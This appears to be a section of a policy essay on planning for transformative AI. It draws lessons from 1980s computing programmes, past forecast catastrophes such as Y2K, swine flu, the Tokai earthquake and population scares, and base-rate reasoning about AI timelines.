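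DARPA never publicly accounted for the programme's results. In the late 1980s it shifted its attention to high-performance computing (very fast machines for scientific calculation) and let the original programme fade from view. Roland and Shiman think Congress should require a review after any project on this scale. Without one, legislators could not easily tell that the programme had failed to keep its promise about robot vehicles but had made real progress in speech recognition.

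### What kept its value

Participants mention skilled people more than any other benefit. The *New York Times* story credited the Fifth Generation project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers, many more than ICOT employed. Oakley makes a similar case for Alvey. This is plausible, since someone who has learned to program parallel machines can use the skill elsewhere. But much of the testimony comes from people who ran or worked with the programmes, and they do not estimate what the engineers would have done otherwise.

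Shared tools and services also lasted. MOSIS let university researchers test their own chip designs, whichever approach to computing they favoured. In speech recognition, DARPA's Charles Wayne introduced a standard library of spoken sounds and annual contests in which teams ran their systems on the same samples. By late 1989, one system could recognise a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy. Such tests stay useful when a method fails, because researchers can use them to judge its replacement.

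Treleaven argued in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the planning was valuable in itself. He thought the most important part of the project was how MITI gathered expert opinion from around the world, built a consensus and passed the result to Japanese industry. That consensus also committed ICOT to the wrong hardware, so the benefit was mixed at best.

Specialised machines lost their value fastest. DARPA equipped many laboratories with computers built to run Lisp, the programming language that American AI researchers preferred, just as the field was turning to ordinary workstations. According to the Good Science Project, DARPA spent most of this money on machines that were essentially obsolete within a couple of years. ICOT's largest computers are now in a museum. Thinking Machines, which made massively parallel computers with heavy DARPA support, filed for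 bankruptcy in 1994, although massively parallel computing later became very important.

### What the cuts cost

The AI cuts of the 1970s left a shortage that governments later paid to repair. Kahn believed that the United States had talented computer researchers who had lacked money since the mid-1970s, and he saw Strategic Computing partly as a way to support them. In Britain, Alvey's committee wanted universities to produce 780 more graduates in information technology. When Lord Avebury asked whether the government would pay for them, Lord Trefgarne promised only to write to him. Britain had reduced its support for AI after Lighthill's report, and ten years later it was trying to expand the field quickly while skilled people were scarce.

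DARPA came close to repeating this mistake. Jack Schwartz, who took over its computing office in 1987, cut AI funding because he preferred to back whatever was already advancing quickly. His successor, Barry Boehm, arrived sceptical of AI but soon decided that it could still produce good technology. Leading researchers also persuaded him that the field might not survive without DARPA's money, so he restored the funding, with more modest goals. The cut lasted about two years, which was short enough for most research groups to recover.

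The most important work to lose favour was on neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the connections between brain cells and underlie almost all of today's leading AI systems. Strategic Computing took some interest in them in the late 1980s, under the name "new connectionism", but Roland and Shiman report that this interest faded before the programme ended.

It is hard to know how long these decisions delayed progress. Neural networks and modern machine translation needed far more computing power and digital text than anyone had in 1966 or 1990, so steady funding might have brought today's systems forward by only a few years. The lack of support would still have discouraged students from entering the field and left fewer people ready to use faster computers when they came.

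Generously funded programmes can also miss important work. DARPA's managers left computer networking out of Strategic Computing for most of the programme. Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee was meanwhile developing the World Wide Web with almost no funding.

### How far the comparison holds today

More than a billion people now use AI, and the leading developers earn large and fast-growing revenues, whereas the programmes of the 1980s had very few users when their funding ended. After a stall today, people would keep using existing systems, much as the US Air Force kept using machine translation after the ALPAC report. Expert systems and other AI techniques also continued to spread through cars, medical devices and consumer electronics after the programmes behind them closed.

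Private companies and investors now provide most of the money, and they spend far more than Strategic Computing's $1 billion over ten years. No single committee could end AI research as ALPAC and Lighthill helped to do in their countries. But investors who lose confidence can withdraw within months, whereas MITI supported its project for eleven years despite growing doubts. Revenue from existing products would give the largest developers some protection, but start-ups with few customers would have much less.

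A slowdown would therefore probably affect different work than past cuts did. Companies would protect the products that earn money. Long-term university research, unfashionable methods and AI safety research have few paying customers, so they depend more on governments, charities and whatever companies can spare. If officials responded to a fall in AI share prices by cutting these budgets too, they would repeat the mistake of the 1970s at a time when unemployed researchers were unusually cheap to hire.

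The warning about specialised hardware applies less strongly to today's AI chips, which are more flexible than Lisp machines because they can run many kinds of neural network and some scientific calculations. But they lose value as newer chips appear, and they might not suit a very different approach to AI. Stevens advised Japan to concentrate public research on software for general-purpose machines and leave hardware to industry. A government that wants to give its universities computing power can follow much of that advice by renting capacity or buying it in stages.

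Public programmes still need reviews that examine the rest of the industry as well as their own progress. A government building a national AI system, for example, could check every year whether a cheaper public model already does the same job. It should also decide at the start whether it is paying for basic research or for a product. Stevens thought confusion over this had made the Fifth Generation project almost impossible to judge. The same confusion could lead a government to close a good research programme because it had no product to sell.

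Fear of a foreign rival was a poor guide to how much to spend. The United States spent more than twice as much on Strategic Computing as Japan spent on the project that had alarmed it, and Roland and Shiman conclude that the American lead in AI and software grew over the decade. They also report that even some of the American programme's supporters believed Japan had taken the wrong approach from the start. Rivals' AI systems are easier to assess now, because outsiders can test the ones that companies release. Governments know much less about the systems that rivals keep private, so they could still spend large sums trying to match a programme that is making no progress.

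## What happened when societies organised around a predicted catastrophe?

Some planning for transformative AI prepares for disasters, such as mass unemployment or AI systems that people can no longer control. If the technology stalls, that work may look wasted. Governments faced a similar problem between the 1960s and the 1990s, when experts warned them of a worldwide computer failure, a deadly flu, a great earthquake, mass starvation and two volcanic eruptions. Officials had to decide how much to do before anyone knew whether the warnings were right.

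### The year-2000 computer bug

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so 1998 became 98. Few of them expected their programs to last until 2000, when a computer might read "00" as 1900. It could then reject a valid credit card, miscalculate someone's age or shut down. The worst fear was that many systems would fail at once and bring down others, cutting off power, water and banking.

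Part of this forecast had good evidence behind it, because small failures began years early. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a 104-year-old American woman who was invited to join a class of four-year-olds in 1992 because her birth year was recorded as "88". In 1997 Chrysler closed an assembly plant and set its clocks to 31 December 1999 as a test, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. Forecasters knew much less about embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, pumps and factory equipment. There were about 7 billion of these in 1996, often poorly documented.

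Companies listed their systems, searched the code for dates, and repaired or replaced what they found. Some expanded every year to four digits. Others chose a cheaper patch that kept two-digit years and assigned the century by a rule, for example treating 00 to 19 as the 2000s and 20 to 99 as the 1900s. Auditors added urgency by telling clients they needed proof that their essential systems would keep working. President Clinton set up a national council in February 1998, and a centre backed by the United Nations began helping countries share solutions a year later.

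Estimates of the worldwide cost of Y2K run from $300 billion to $500 billion, but nobody measured it well. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, attributes the $500 billion estimate to a *Newsweek* journalist. It puts American spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government.

Hundreds of faults appeared after midnight, most of them minor. Slot machines stopped in Delaware, and a New York video shop charged a customer $91,250 because its computer showed a film as a century overdue. A faulty repair stopped the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In a much more serious failure, software in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

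The Senate committee judged the spending necessary, but Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concluded that most of the money spent specifically on the bug was wasted. Both Quiggin and Thomas had been involved with the issue before assessing it. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had publicly called the threat exaggerated in 1999, and Thomas had led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on the bug.

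### The preparedness paradox

When preparation prevents harm, the warning looks mistaken, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. An interviewee in Slate described it as a political problem with precaution, because people who avoid a disaster have no evidence that they avoided it. Some people now cite the Y2K bug as a reason to ignore warnings about climate change or AI.

The paradox can also protect bad decisions from criticism. As Quiggin points out, officials who recommended a complete overhaul could credit it if nothing went wrong. Those who recommended waiting would have saved their employers money but risked blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if anything broke. A quiet New Year's Day could mean that the repairs worked or that they were unnecessary, so investigators have to look at systems that nobody repaired to find out which.

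Quiggin's main evidence comes from countries and organisations that did little to prepare. Italy's official committee on the Y2K bug first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the New Year. Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did the many small firms and schools that had not prepared. Quiggin believes most organisations could have fixed faults as they appeared, and needed to repair in advance only the systems that had to run without interruption.

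Defenders of the spending reply that the unprepared benefited from other people's work. The Conversation notes that corrected software went out worldwide, including to users who had done nothing. Automated tools also cut the cost of repairs from $1 or $2 per line of code to a few cents, so countries that started late could catch up quickly. Many of them set their computers' clocks back or kept extra staff ready to work by hand. Quiggin asks why Australia should not have waited too, if waiting was so cheap, but nobody would have paid for the tools if every country had waited.

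Italy may also have done more than its reputation suggests. The UN-backed centre estimated that in 1999 the United States spent about $195 per telephone line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38, using telephone lines as a rough guide to how much each country relied on computers. These figures probably understate the gap in total spending, since American organisations had done much of their work before 1999.

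Tests run before 2000 are better evidence of the Y2K threat than either side's comparison of countries. Visa found that about one card terminal in ten, or 1.3 million worldwide, could not handle cards that expired in 2000. When engineers at a Swedish nuclear plant moved the clocks forward, the computers shut down the reactor. Repairs prevented these failures from recurring at a worse time. Testing of embedded chips in late 1999 suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, compared with forecasts of 2–3% a year earlier. Y2K was a serious threat to billing, payroll and payments, but a far smaller one to lifts and power stations than experts had feared.

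More organisations could probably have waited for faults to appear, as Quiggin argues. Surveys before the date found that over 70% of companies had already had such faults, and the public had noticed almost none of them. But waiting works only if someone can see that a system has failed. The British screening software kept producing plausible results, and nobody found the error until a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

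Nobody fully evaluated the response to the Y2K bug. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion and published a 17-page report. In the United States, a House subcommittee concluded that the federal money was not wasted, but Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) reported that the subcommittee did not really know whether some of it was. The research firm IDC estimated that exaggeration of the threat had cost $70 billion worldwide, about a fifth of its estimate of total spending. New Zealand's Y2K commissioner told Barton that IDC's logic was flawed because it relied on countries such as Russia and Vietnam that depended less on computers.

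### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an American army base in New Jersey, fell ill, and one died after an overnight hike. Laboratory tests showed that he and several others had swine flu. Experts believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed some 20 million people by the estimates of the time. Investigators found 13 sick men and signs that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, but no human spread anywhere else in the world.

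The best account of what followed is *The Swine Flu Affair*, the official review by Neustadt and Fineberg (1978). Many specialists thought that pandemics happened roughly once a decade, so another was nearly due. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading expert, put the interval at exactly 11 years, based on outbreaks in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Most of the government's scientific advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not state or compare these figures when they met in March. They agreed only that a pandemic was possible and that most people under 50 had no protection.

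David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), wanted to vaccinate everyone before the next winter. Manufacturers needed an early decision because they had to order the eggs in which they grow flu vaccine, but the decision to start injecting people could have waited. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would justify moving from a stockpile to mass vaccination, but the meeting ended without an answer. Sencer presented production and vaccination as a single choice, and President Ford announced the whole programme that month.

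Congress provided $135 million and later passed a law on who would be liable for vaccine injuries. Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after their injections, and ten health authorities suspended the programme for several days. The deaths were coincidental. CDC staff had expected some coincidental deaths among so many old people, but officials had not warned the public for fear of discouraging them from getting vaccinated.

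More than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine by 16 December, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. The pandemic never came. Outside Fort Dix, doctors found only one case they could not trace directly to pigs. But they had begun to see Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. Early estimates put the risk at about 1 in 105,000, eleven times the normal rate, and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would mean about 380 cases and 20 deaths. The government suspended the programme, and Sencer later lost his job.

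Neustadt and Fineberg criticise the experts' confidence in theories with little evidence and the failure to set conditions for reconsidering the plan. They do not blame party politics. They would have prepared the vaccine but waited before using it for a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. As it was, Ford had no clear grounds for changing course during the summer, because his advisers kept telling him a pandemic was possible.

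Waiting would also have been risky. Some officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated their populations within two months of a new outbreak. But the programme vaccinated only 6.4 million people in its busiest week, and at that pace vaccinating 200 million would have taken more than seven months. Public alarm would have sped up vaccination, but a fast-moving virus might still have spread faster. A plan to wait would have needed a sensitive trigger, and states would have had to rehearse their part.

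Some of the work was useful afterwards. CDC's new monitoring system was good enough to detect the rare side effect, and it gave officials practice in tracking disease. In January 1977, another strain of flu broke out in a Florida nursing home, and the government had stored vaccine that covered both strains. The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, held a public meeting where outside experts questioned the case for releasing the vaccine, and then released it for people at high risk.

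### Japan's wait for the Tokai earthquake

Also in 1976, the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could strike the Tokai region, south-west of Tokyo, at any time. Great earthquakes had repeatedly broken the plate boundary along Japan's southern coast. The most recent ones, in the 1940s, had missed the section under Suruga Bay, where strain had been building since 1854.

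Japan's parliament responded in 1978 with the Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Act. The Japan Meteorological Agency would monitor the ground around the clock for small movements that might precede the main shock. If experts judged that an earthquake was imminent, the prime minister would issue a warning, trains would stop, banks and schools would close, and people would leave the areas most at risk. The plan depended on detectable movements occurring before the earthquake. The main evidence that they would was a set of survey measurements from the time of the 1944 earthquake, which seemed to show the land tilting shortly beforehand.

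The government never had reason to issue the warning. In January 1995 an earthquake struck Kobe, far to the west, where many residents thought the risk of earthquakes was low, and killed more than 6,400 people. In March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off the north-east coast caused a tsunami that left more than 18,000 people dead or missing. Officials had forecast earthquakes off that coast too, but much smaller ones.

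The government paid for instruments, research and preparations in Tokai for decades, and a false warning would have cost the economy hundreds of billions of yen a day. The focus on Tokai may also have led people elsewhere to feel safe, although nobody can say how many people died as a result.

In *Shake-up time for Japanese seismology* (2011), Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, pointed out that the deadly earthquakes since 1979 had struck places that official maps showed as relatively low-risk, and called for the government to abandon the Tokai prediction system. After the Kobe earthquake, the government had already begun to put more emphasis on long-term probabilities and less on short-term prediction. In 2017 it accepted that scientists could not predict earthquakes with the certainty that the 1978 system required.

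The agency now issues advisories for the whole southern coast when the risk appears higher than usual. It issued its first in August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake, and asked people to check their supplies and escape routes for a week while carrying on with daily life. No great earthquake followed that week. Many false alarms of this kind would cause far less disruption than a shutdown.

Japan's general precautions, which don't depend on knowing where the next earthquake will be, have a better record than its prediction system. Most people who died in the Kobe earthquake were in older buildings, especially wooden houses, and buildings that met the stricter code of 1981 held up much better. During the 2011 earthquake, automatic systems braked the bullet trains in the north-east, and none carrying passengers derailed.

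### The population forecasts

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast mass starvation in the 1970s. Medicine and sanitation had cut death rates, populations in poor countries were growing quickly, and Ehrlich did not believe harvests could keep up. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study for the Club of Rome, added the dangers of pollution and exhausted resources. Its main scenario placed collapse in the twenty-first century, so the 1970s could not prove it wrong.

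Starvation on the scale Ehrlich expected never came. Terrible famines did occur, including one in Bangladesh in 1974, but new crop varieties, fertiliser and irrigation raised harvests faster than he had thought possible. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a sceptical essay about such forecasts, credits industry with solving these problems. It also notes that most wealthy countries made pollution controls compulsory in the 1970s, so governments did act, at least partly, on the warnings about pollution.

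India's government had promoted family planning since 1952. In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency and suspended many civil liberties, and her son Sanjay made sterilisation one of his main causes. Officials had quotas to meet, and some withheld pay, housing or licences from people who refused the operation. In some places the police rounded men up. Doctors sterilised about 8 million people in the year to March 1977. An official inquiry, the Shah Commission, later recorded more than 1,700 deaths connected with the operations.

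Historians disagree about how much the forecasts contributed to this. In *Fatal Misconception* (2008), Matthew Connelly stresses an international movement of foundations, UN bodies and Western governments that gave India money, advice and praise for reducing births. Emma Tarlo's *Unsettling Memories* (2003) concentrates on Delhi, where officials made housing plots depend on sterilisation and poor people traded the certificates. The two accounts are largely compatible. Fear of overpopulation gave the campaign its purpose and much of its foreign support, but the same forecasts reached many countries that never forced anyone to have surgery. In India, the emergency had weakened the courts, press and opposition that might have stopped the campaign.

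In 1980, China began enforcing a one-child limit for most couples. Susan Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* (2008) gives a central role to Song Jian, a missile scientist who had learned in Europe about work that applied engineering mathematics to population. Song's group projected that China could have more than 4 billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. Greenhalgh argues that these figures made a drastic limit seem scientifically necessary.

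Song seems to have played a smaller role, because party leaders were already encouraging one-child families in 1979, before his projections reached a wide audience. They had also promised large increases in income per person by 2000. The projections probably helped turn a preference into a strict rule and silence critics who favoured a gentler policy.

Under China's one-child policy, doctors sterilised more than 20 million people in 1983 alone, and many women had abortions under pressure. Because many parents preferred sons, the limit also left China with far more boys than girls. The government claimed that the policy had prevented 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai reject that figure in *Challenging Myths about China's One-Child Policy* (2015), partly because most of the fall in Chinese birth rates came in the 1970s, before the policy began. The campaign to lower births in that decade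 was often coercive too, but rising incomes and schooling would probably have continued the decline without a one-child limit.

### Two volcanoes

In July 1976 La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began to throw out steam and ash. Officials remembered the 1902 eruption of Mont Pelée on nearby Martinique, which had killed about 28,000 people. Some scientists thought fresh magma was rising and might cause a similar eruption, but the volcanologist Haroun Tazieff thought the explosions came from heated groundwater and posed little threat to the towns.

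On 15 August the authorities ordered about 70,000 people to leave. Most stayed away for more than three months, and there was no major eruption. By one later estimate the crisis cost Guadeloupe about 60% of a year's economic output. Tazieff had been right about the outcome, but *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano* (Hincks et al., 2014) reanalysed the evidence available at the time, including its uncertainties, and found that it supported evacuation.

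Nevado del Ruiz, a volcano in Colombia, began showing signs of unrest in late 1984. Its summit had a thick ice cap, and mudflows from earlier eruptions had buried the ground where the town of Armero now stood. In October 1985 Colombian scientists presented a map that placed Armero in the path of future mudflows. Some officials and journalists called the map alarmist, and the authorities did not evacuate the town.

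The volcano erupted on the evening of 13 November. Ash had fallen on Armero that afternoon, and residents had heard advice to stay calm and indoors. The eruption was fairly small, but it melted enough ice to send mudflows down the valleys. They took more than two hours to reach the town, and many of the people who died could have walked to higher ground in that time. About 23,000 people died, most of them in Armero.

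In *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, Barry Voight (1990) blamed human error. He concluded that the authorities delayed until it was too late because they were unwilling to bear the cost of an early evacuation or a false alarm. The hazard map had correctly shown the danger, but scientists could not say when the eruption would happen, and the town of Armero had no reliable system for ordering people out at night.

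### Averted, mistaken, misplaced or ignored

The Year 2000 computer bug is the clearest example of a harm that people averted, though forecasters were wrong about embedded chips. The forecasts of a swine flu pandemic and of mass starvation in the 1970s were wrong, as was the fear of a major eruption in Guadeloupe. Japan was right to expect a terrible earthquake but prepared most intensively for one that did not come. The warning at Nevado del Ruiz was correct, but the people who could have acted on it did not.

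These labels describe outcomes, which are a poor guide to whether a decision was sensible. An official who evacuates every time there is a one in five chance of a deadly eruption will evacuate people unnecessarily four times out of five, but may still save many lives. The evacuation of Guadeloupe looks excessive on its own, but it looks more reasonable as a false alarm under a policy that would have saved most of the people in Armero.

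The preparations differed more than the forecasts did:

| Preparation | Could people reverse it? | Coercion | Use against other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer repairs | The money was gone, but the repairs did little harm | Low, mostly pressure from auditors and regulators | High |
| Swine flu vaccination | Officials could stop at once, but could not undo injuries | Low, since people could refuse | Moderate, through disease monitoring |
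| Tokai prediction system | Yes, though officials took decades to retreat | Low unless a warning came, then high | Low |
| Stronger Japanese buildings | Not easily, but there was little reason to | Moderate, through building rules | High |
| Sterilisation in India | Rarely | Severe | Very low |
| China's one-child limit | The rule could change, but not its effects on families | Severe | Very low |
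| Evacuation of Guadeloupe | Yes, at a high cost | High but temporary | Low |

Y2K computer repairs had the largest side benefits. The Senate committee reported that many organisations made their first accurate list of the computers they owned, documented how old systems worked, and replaced some of the worst. For the first time, emergency managers in all 50 states were on duty and in contact with the federal government simultaneously. These benefits don't justify all the spending, since companies could have bought many of them for less, but they would have remained even if the bug had been harmless.

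Coercion did the most lasting damage, especially when officials used it to impose permanent measures. Population growth is slow, so India and China had time to try schooling, contraception and better farming first, and to stop if the forecasts turned out to be wrong. In Armero, compulsory evacuation would have been defensible because the danger was imminent, the possible loss was enormous and people could have gone home afterwards.

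The swine flu programme combined steps that officials could have taken separately. Ordering eggs and making vaccine had to begin early, and cost little compared with a pandemic. Injecting tens of millions of healthy people carried a medical risk and could not be undone. A government preparing for dangerous AI can divide its plans in the same way. It can train staff and test emergency systems now, while setting out what evidence would justify measures that are costly or hard to undo.

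## Is the status quo the safer bet?

Most dramatic forecasts do not come true, so a planner might bet against all of them. With AI, this would mean betting both that transformative AI will not arrive within the plan's timeframe and that it will not cause a disaster if it does arrive. Many arguments for expecting continuity support only one of these bets.

### Forecasts of technological doom

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about industry and society, argued in Palladium in April 2026 that popular forecasts of technological doom follow a pattern. In his account, intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, such as extreme warming or a planet covered in radioactive dust. Their reasoning is usually sound, but the public takes little notice. Some then use looser assumptions to describe vividly how the disaster could happen within a decade or two,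 while presenting this as only one possibility. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story without the caveats. The public waits 20 or 30 years for the disaster and then loses interest, even though nobody has refuted the original argument.

Landau-Taylor thinks it is weak reasoning to conclude that a technology will arrive soon because it is possible in principle, and he sees this reasoning in AI forecasts too. He also doubts that surveys of AI researchers are informative about when superhuman AI will arrive. If he is right about the surveys, they are no better evidence for a late date than for an early one. He does not rule out a technological catastrophe, and he thinks people should judge each forecast on its technical merits.

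Landau-Taylor dates the pattern to the end of the First World War, when writers and politicians began to expect that the next war would destroy civilisation. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, made this prediction in Parliament in 1932. He was wrong about civilisation but right that another great war was coming and that aircraft would devastate cities. By Landau-Taylor's own estimate, the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population. A government that had dismissed Baldwin because predictions of doom are usually wrong would have been badly unprepared.

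The figure of 20 to 30 years only roughly fits his own examples. He writes that the fear of a permanently radioactive Earth lasted a decade or two. The fear of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks out the sun, spread in the 1980s and faded after the Cold War ended. Fear of climate catastrophe reached the public in the late 1980s and was still strong in 2021, more than 30 years later. He gives no polling data, so the figure is best read as an impression.

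Some of his scientific examples are also weaker than he suggests. He correctly points out that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the upper atmosphere sooner than models had predicted. But the smoke also rose more than 10 kilometres as sunlight heated its soot, and forecasts of nuclear winter rely on this process. Those forecasts describe what would follow a large nuclear war, so they have remained untested since the 1980s.

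On climate, Landau-Taylor is right that a few degrees of warming would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but mainstream scientists never forecast that it would. Their main prediction, that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, was correct. Neil Levy's *Dreaming of the End of the World* reports that almost no experts in the 1970s predicted an ice age, though sceptics often say they did, and that most scientific papers on the subject in that decade predicted warming.

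James Lewis makes a blunter version of the argument in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the American think tank CSIS. He describes fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. For example, he contrasts a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people with the 7 million deaths from Covid-19 over three years. But 7 million is roughly the number of deaths that countries reported. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the warning was much closer to the truth than Lewis implies.

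### "Nothing ever happens"

Prediction market traders sum up the case for continuity with the slogan "nothing ever happens". A contract on these markets resolves "Yes" if a stated event occurs, and most resolve "No". In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) found that 38% of about 210,000 contracts on the American exchange Kalshi resolved "Yes". The share was far lower among the 200 market questions that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used to test forecasting software.

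| Questions | Share that resolved "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Kalshi, all contracts | 38% |
| Kalshi, politics | 40% |
| Kalshi, weather | 24% |
| Polymarket, sports, cryptocurrency and politics | 40% |
| Polymarket, politics only | 31% |
| Polymarket, software test set | 11% |
| Metaculus, software test set | 15% |
| Metaculus, usual rate before the pandemic | About 30% |
| Metaculus, early in the pandemic | 54% |

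Polymarket appears in this table with both 11% and 40%, so the figures depend heavily on the choice of questions. They also depend on the wording. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) suggests that "No" is common because question writers have to describe events very specifically. For example, a question about whether a minister will resign by a certain date resolves "No" if the minister resigns a week later. If ten candidates stand for president and each has a contract, nine contracts will resolve "No" even if the election brings major political change. And "Yes" is sometimes the status quo answer, as with a question about whether a prime minister will still be in office in June.

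The share also changes over time. Dubrawski, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a July message, evidently from 2020, by Anthony Aguirre of Metaculus. Historically, about 30% of the site's yes-or-no questions had resolved "Yes", but since 1 March the figure had been 54%, and for questions about the pandemic it was 62%. Forecasters who relied on the 30% rate would have been least accurate during the pandemic, when forecasts mattered most.

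Another distortion works in the opposite direction. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can settle as "Yes" at any time, but it can't settle as "No" until 2030. A researcher who collects all the questions settled so far will therefore find too many events that happened early. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured this effect in 2,018 Metaculus questions. Only 35 had settled before a deadline that was still in the future, but including them raised the rate at which events happened, relative to forecasts, by about 1.5 percentage points.

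Traders already allow for a high share of "No" answers in their prices, so that share alone would not make "No" a good bet. A better test is whether unlikely events happen less often than their prices imply. Le found that they do in political markets, most strongly when the outcome is more than two days away. He converts each price to log odds (the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and estimates what factor to multiply them by to match what happened. For political contracts with more than a month to run, the factor is 1.73. That factor alone would give a contract priced at 10 cents about a 2% chance of paying out.

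That supports some scepticism about dramatic long shots. But the same adjustment turns a price of 90 cents into a 98% chance, so it raises the odds of whatever traders already expect, which is not always the status quo. Le's categories also don't include AI.

Zucker's *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* accepts the slogan in its title as a reasonable default for most questions on most days. Zucker argues that it fails when an event has no close precedent, because people then wait for proof that something is happening before they act. Many experts did this in early 2020, when Covid-19 cases were still few. They also had personal reasons to be cautious about raising the alarm. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, told her family in early February to plan for quarantine, but she was more guarded in print because she did not want to sound alarmist or get ahead of health officials.

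### A base-rate calculation

Experienced forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often a given kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. Nobody has built transformative AI yet, so its base rate is zero, but that does not mean it can never arrive. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace faced a similar problem when he asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far.

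Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, adapted Laplace's method to forecast AGI. The simplest version of his model treats each calendar year as one attempt, with a chance of success that is constant but unknown. Suppose the chance in the first year is 1/v. Each failure is a sign that the task is hard, so after n years without success the chance for the next year falls to 1/(v + n). The chance of failing again is therefore (v + n − 1)/(v + n) in the next year, (v + n)/(v + n + 1) in the year after that, and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together for m years, nearly everything cancels:

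**Chance of no success in the next m years = (v + n − 1) / (v + n + m − 1)**

AI researchers usually date their field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so n = 70 in 2026. If v is 300 and the plan covers ten years, the answer is 369/379, or about 97%.

The value of v is largely a matter of judgement. Davidson considered what first-year chance would be sensible for other kinds of achievement, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he favoured a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and thought anything below 1 in 3,000 or above 1 in 50 would be difficult to justify.

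| First-year chance | No success in the next 10 years | No success in the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 92% | 80% |
| 1 in 100 | 94% | 85% |
| 1 in 300 | 97% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 97% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 99.7% | 99% |

Most of these figures depend little on the past 70 years of AI research. With v at 300, the formula would also have given 97% for the field's first ten years, when there was no record of failure yet. The history matters more if v is small. With v at 50, the chance of ten years without success rises from 83% in 1956 to 92% now. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a clear first attempt, let alone to give it a probability that affects all later ones.

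The formula also gives every year equal weight, although far more people and computers work on AI now than in 1966. If research effort has grown by 10% a year since 1956 and continues to do so, the next ten years will contain about 1.6 times as much effort as the previous 70. If one attempt is a seventieth of all the effort so far, the next decade contains about 112 attempts instead of 10. With v still at 300, the chance of no success falls from 97% to 77%.

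Computing power has grown much faster than that. If it quadruples every year, the total used over the next decade will be about a million times the total used in all earlier years, and the same method makes success practically certain, which is no more believable than the 97%. Davidson avoided such extremes by treating each percentage increase in research or computing power as an attempt, but we can't tell from the history of AI whether that choice is right either.

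Finally, the formula doesn't account for progress. A year counts as one more failure whether AI barely improves or masters a new profession. Davidson left out such evidence deliberately, because he wanted a starting point that forecasters could adjust. His best guess in 2021, now mainly of historical interest, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. That is about twice what the calendar-year formula gives with v at 300, because he also allowed for growth in research and computing.

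### How strong does the evidence need to be?

A base rate can also show how much evidence someone needs to change their mind. To move from a 3% chance of transformative AI within ten years to an even chance, they would need evidence that is about 32 times as likely if the technology is coming in that time as if it isn't. Starting from Davidson's 8%, they would need evidence about 12 times as likely, and starting from 1 in 1,000, about 1,000 times as likely.

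In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky used Davidson's result to argue that forecasts of transformative AI this century do not need extraordinary proof. Davidson's best guess was a 13% chance by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky's own estimates were about 50% and two thirds, a gap he considered fairly small. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which produced most of the studies he relied on.

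Karnofsky also answered several other objections that such forecasts are too wild. One is that if humanity's past and future span a thousand or more centuries, this century seems very unlikely to be the most important. He replied that this century is already unusual, since the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and programmable computers are less than a hundred years old. He still thought that anyone claiming this century is the most important bears some burden of proof.

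The strongest economic objection is that world output has grown by only a few per cent a year for two centuries and shows no sign of taking off. Karnofsky answered that growth accelerated over the much longer run, and that extending this older trend would bring explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. This answer is not fully convincing, because two centuries of steady growth may mean the older trend has ended. Karnofsky himself wrote that steady growth made him particularly sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

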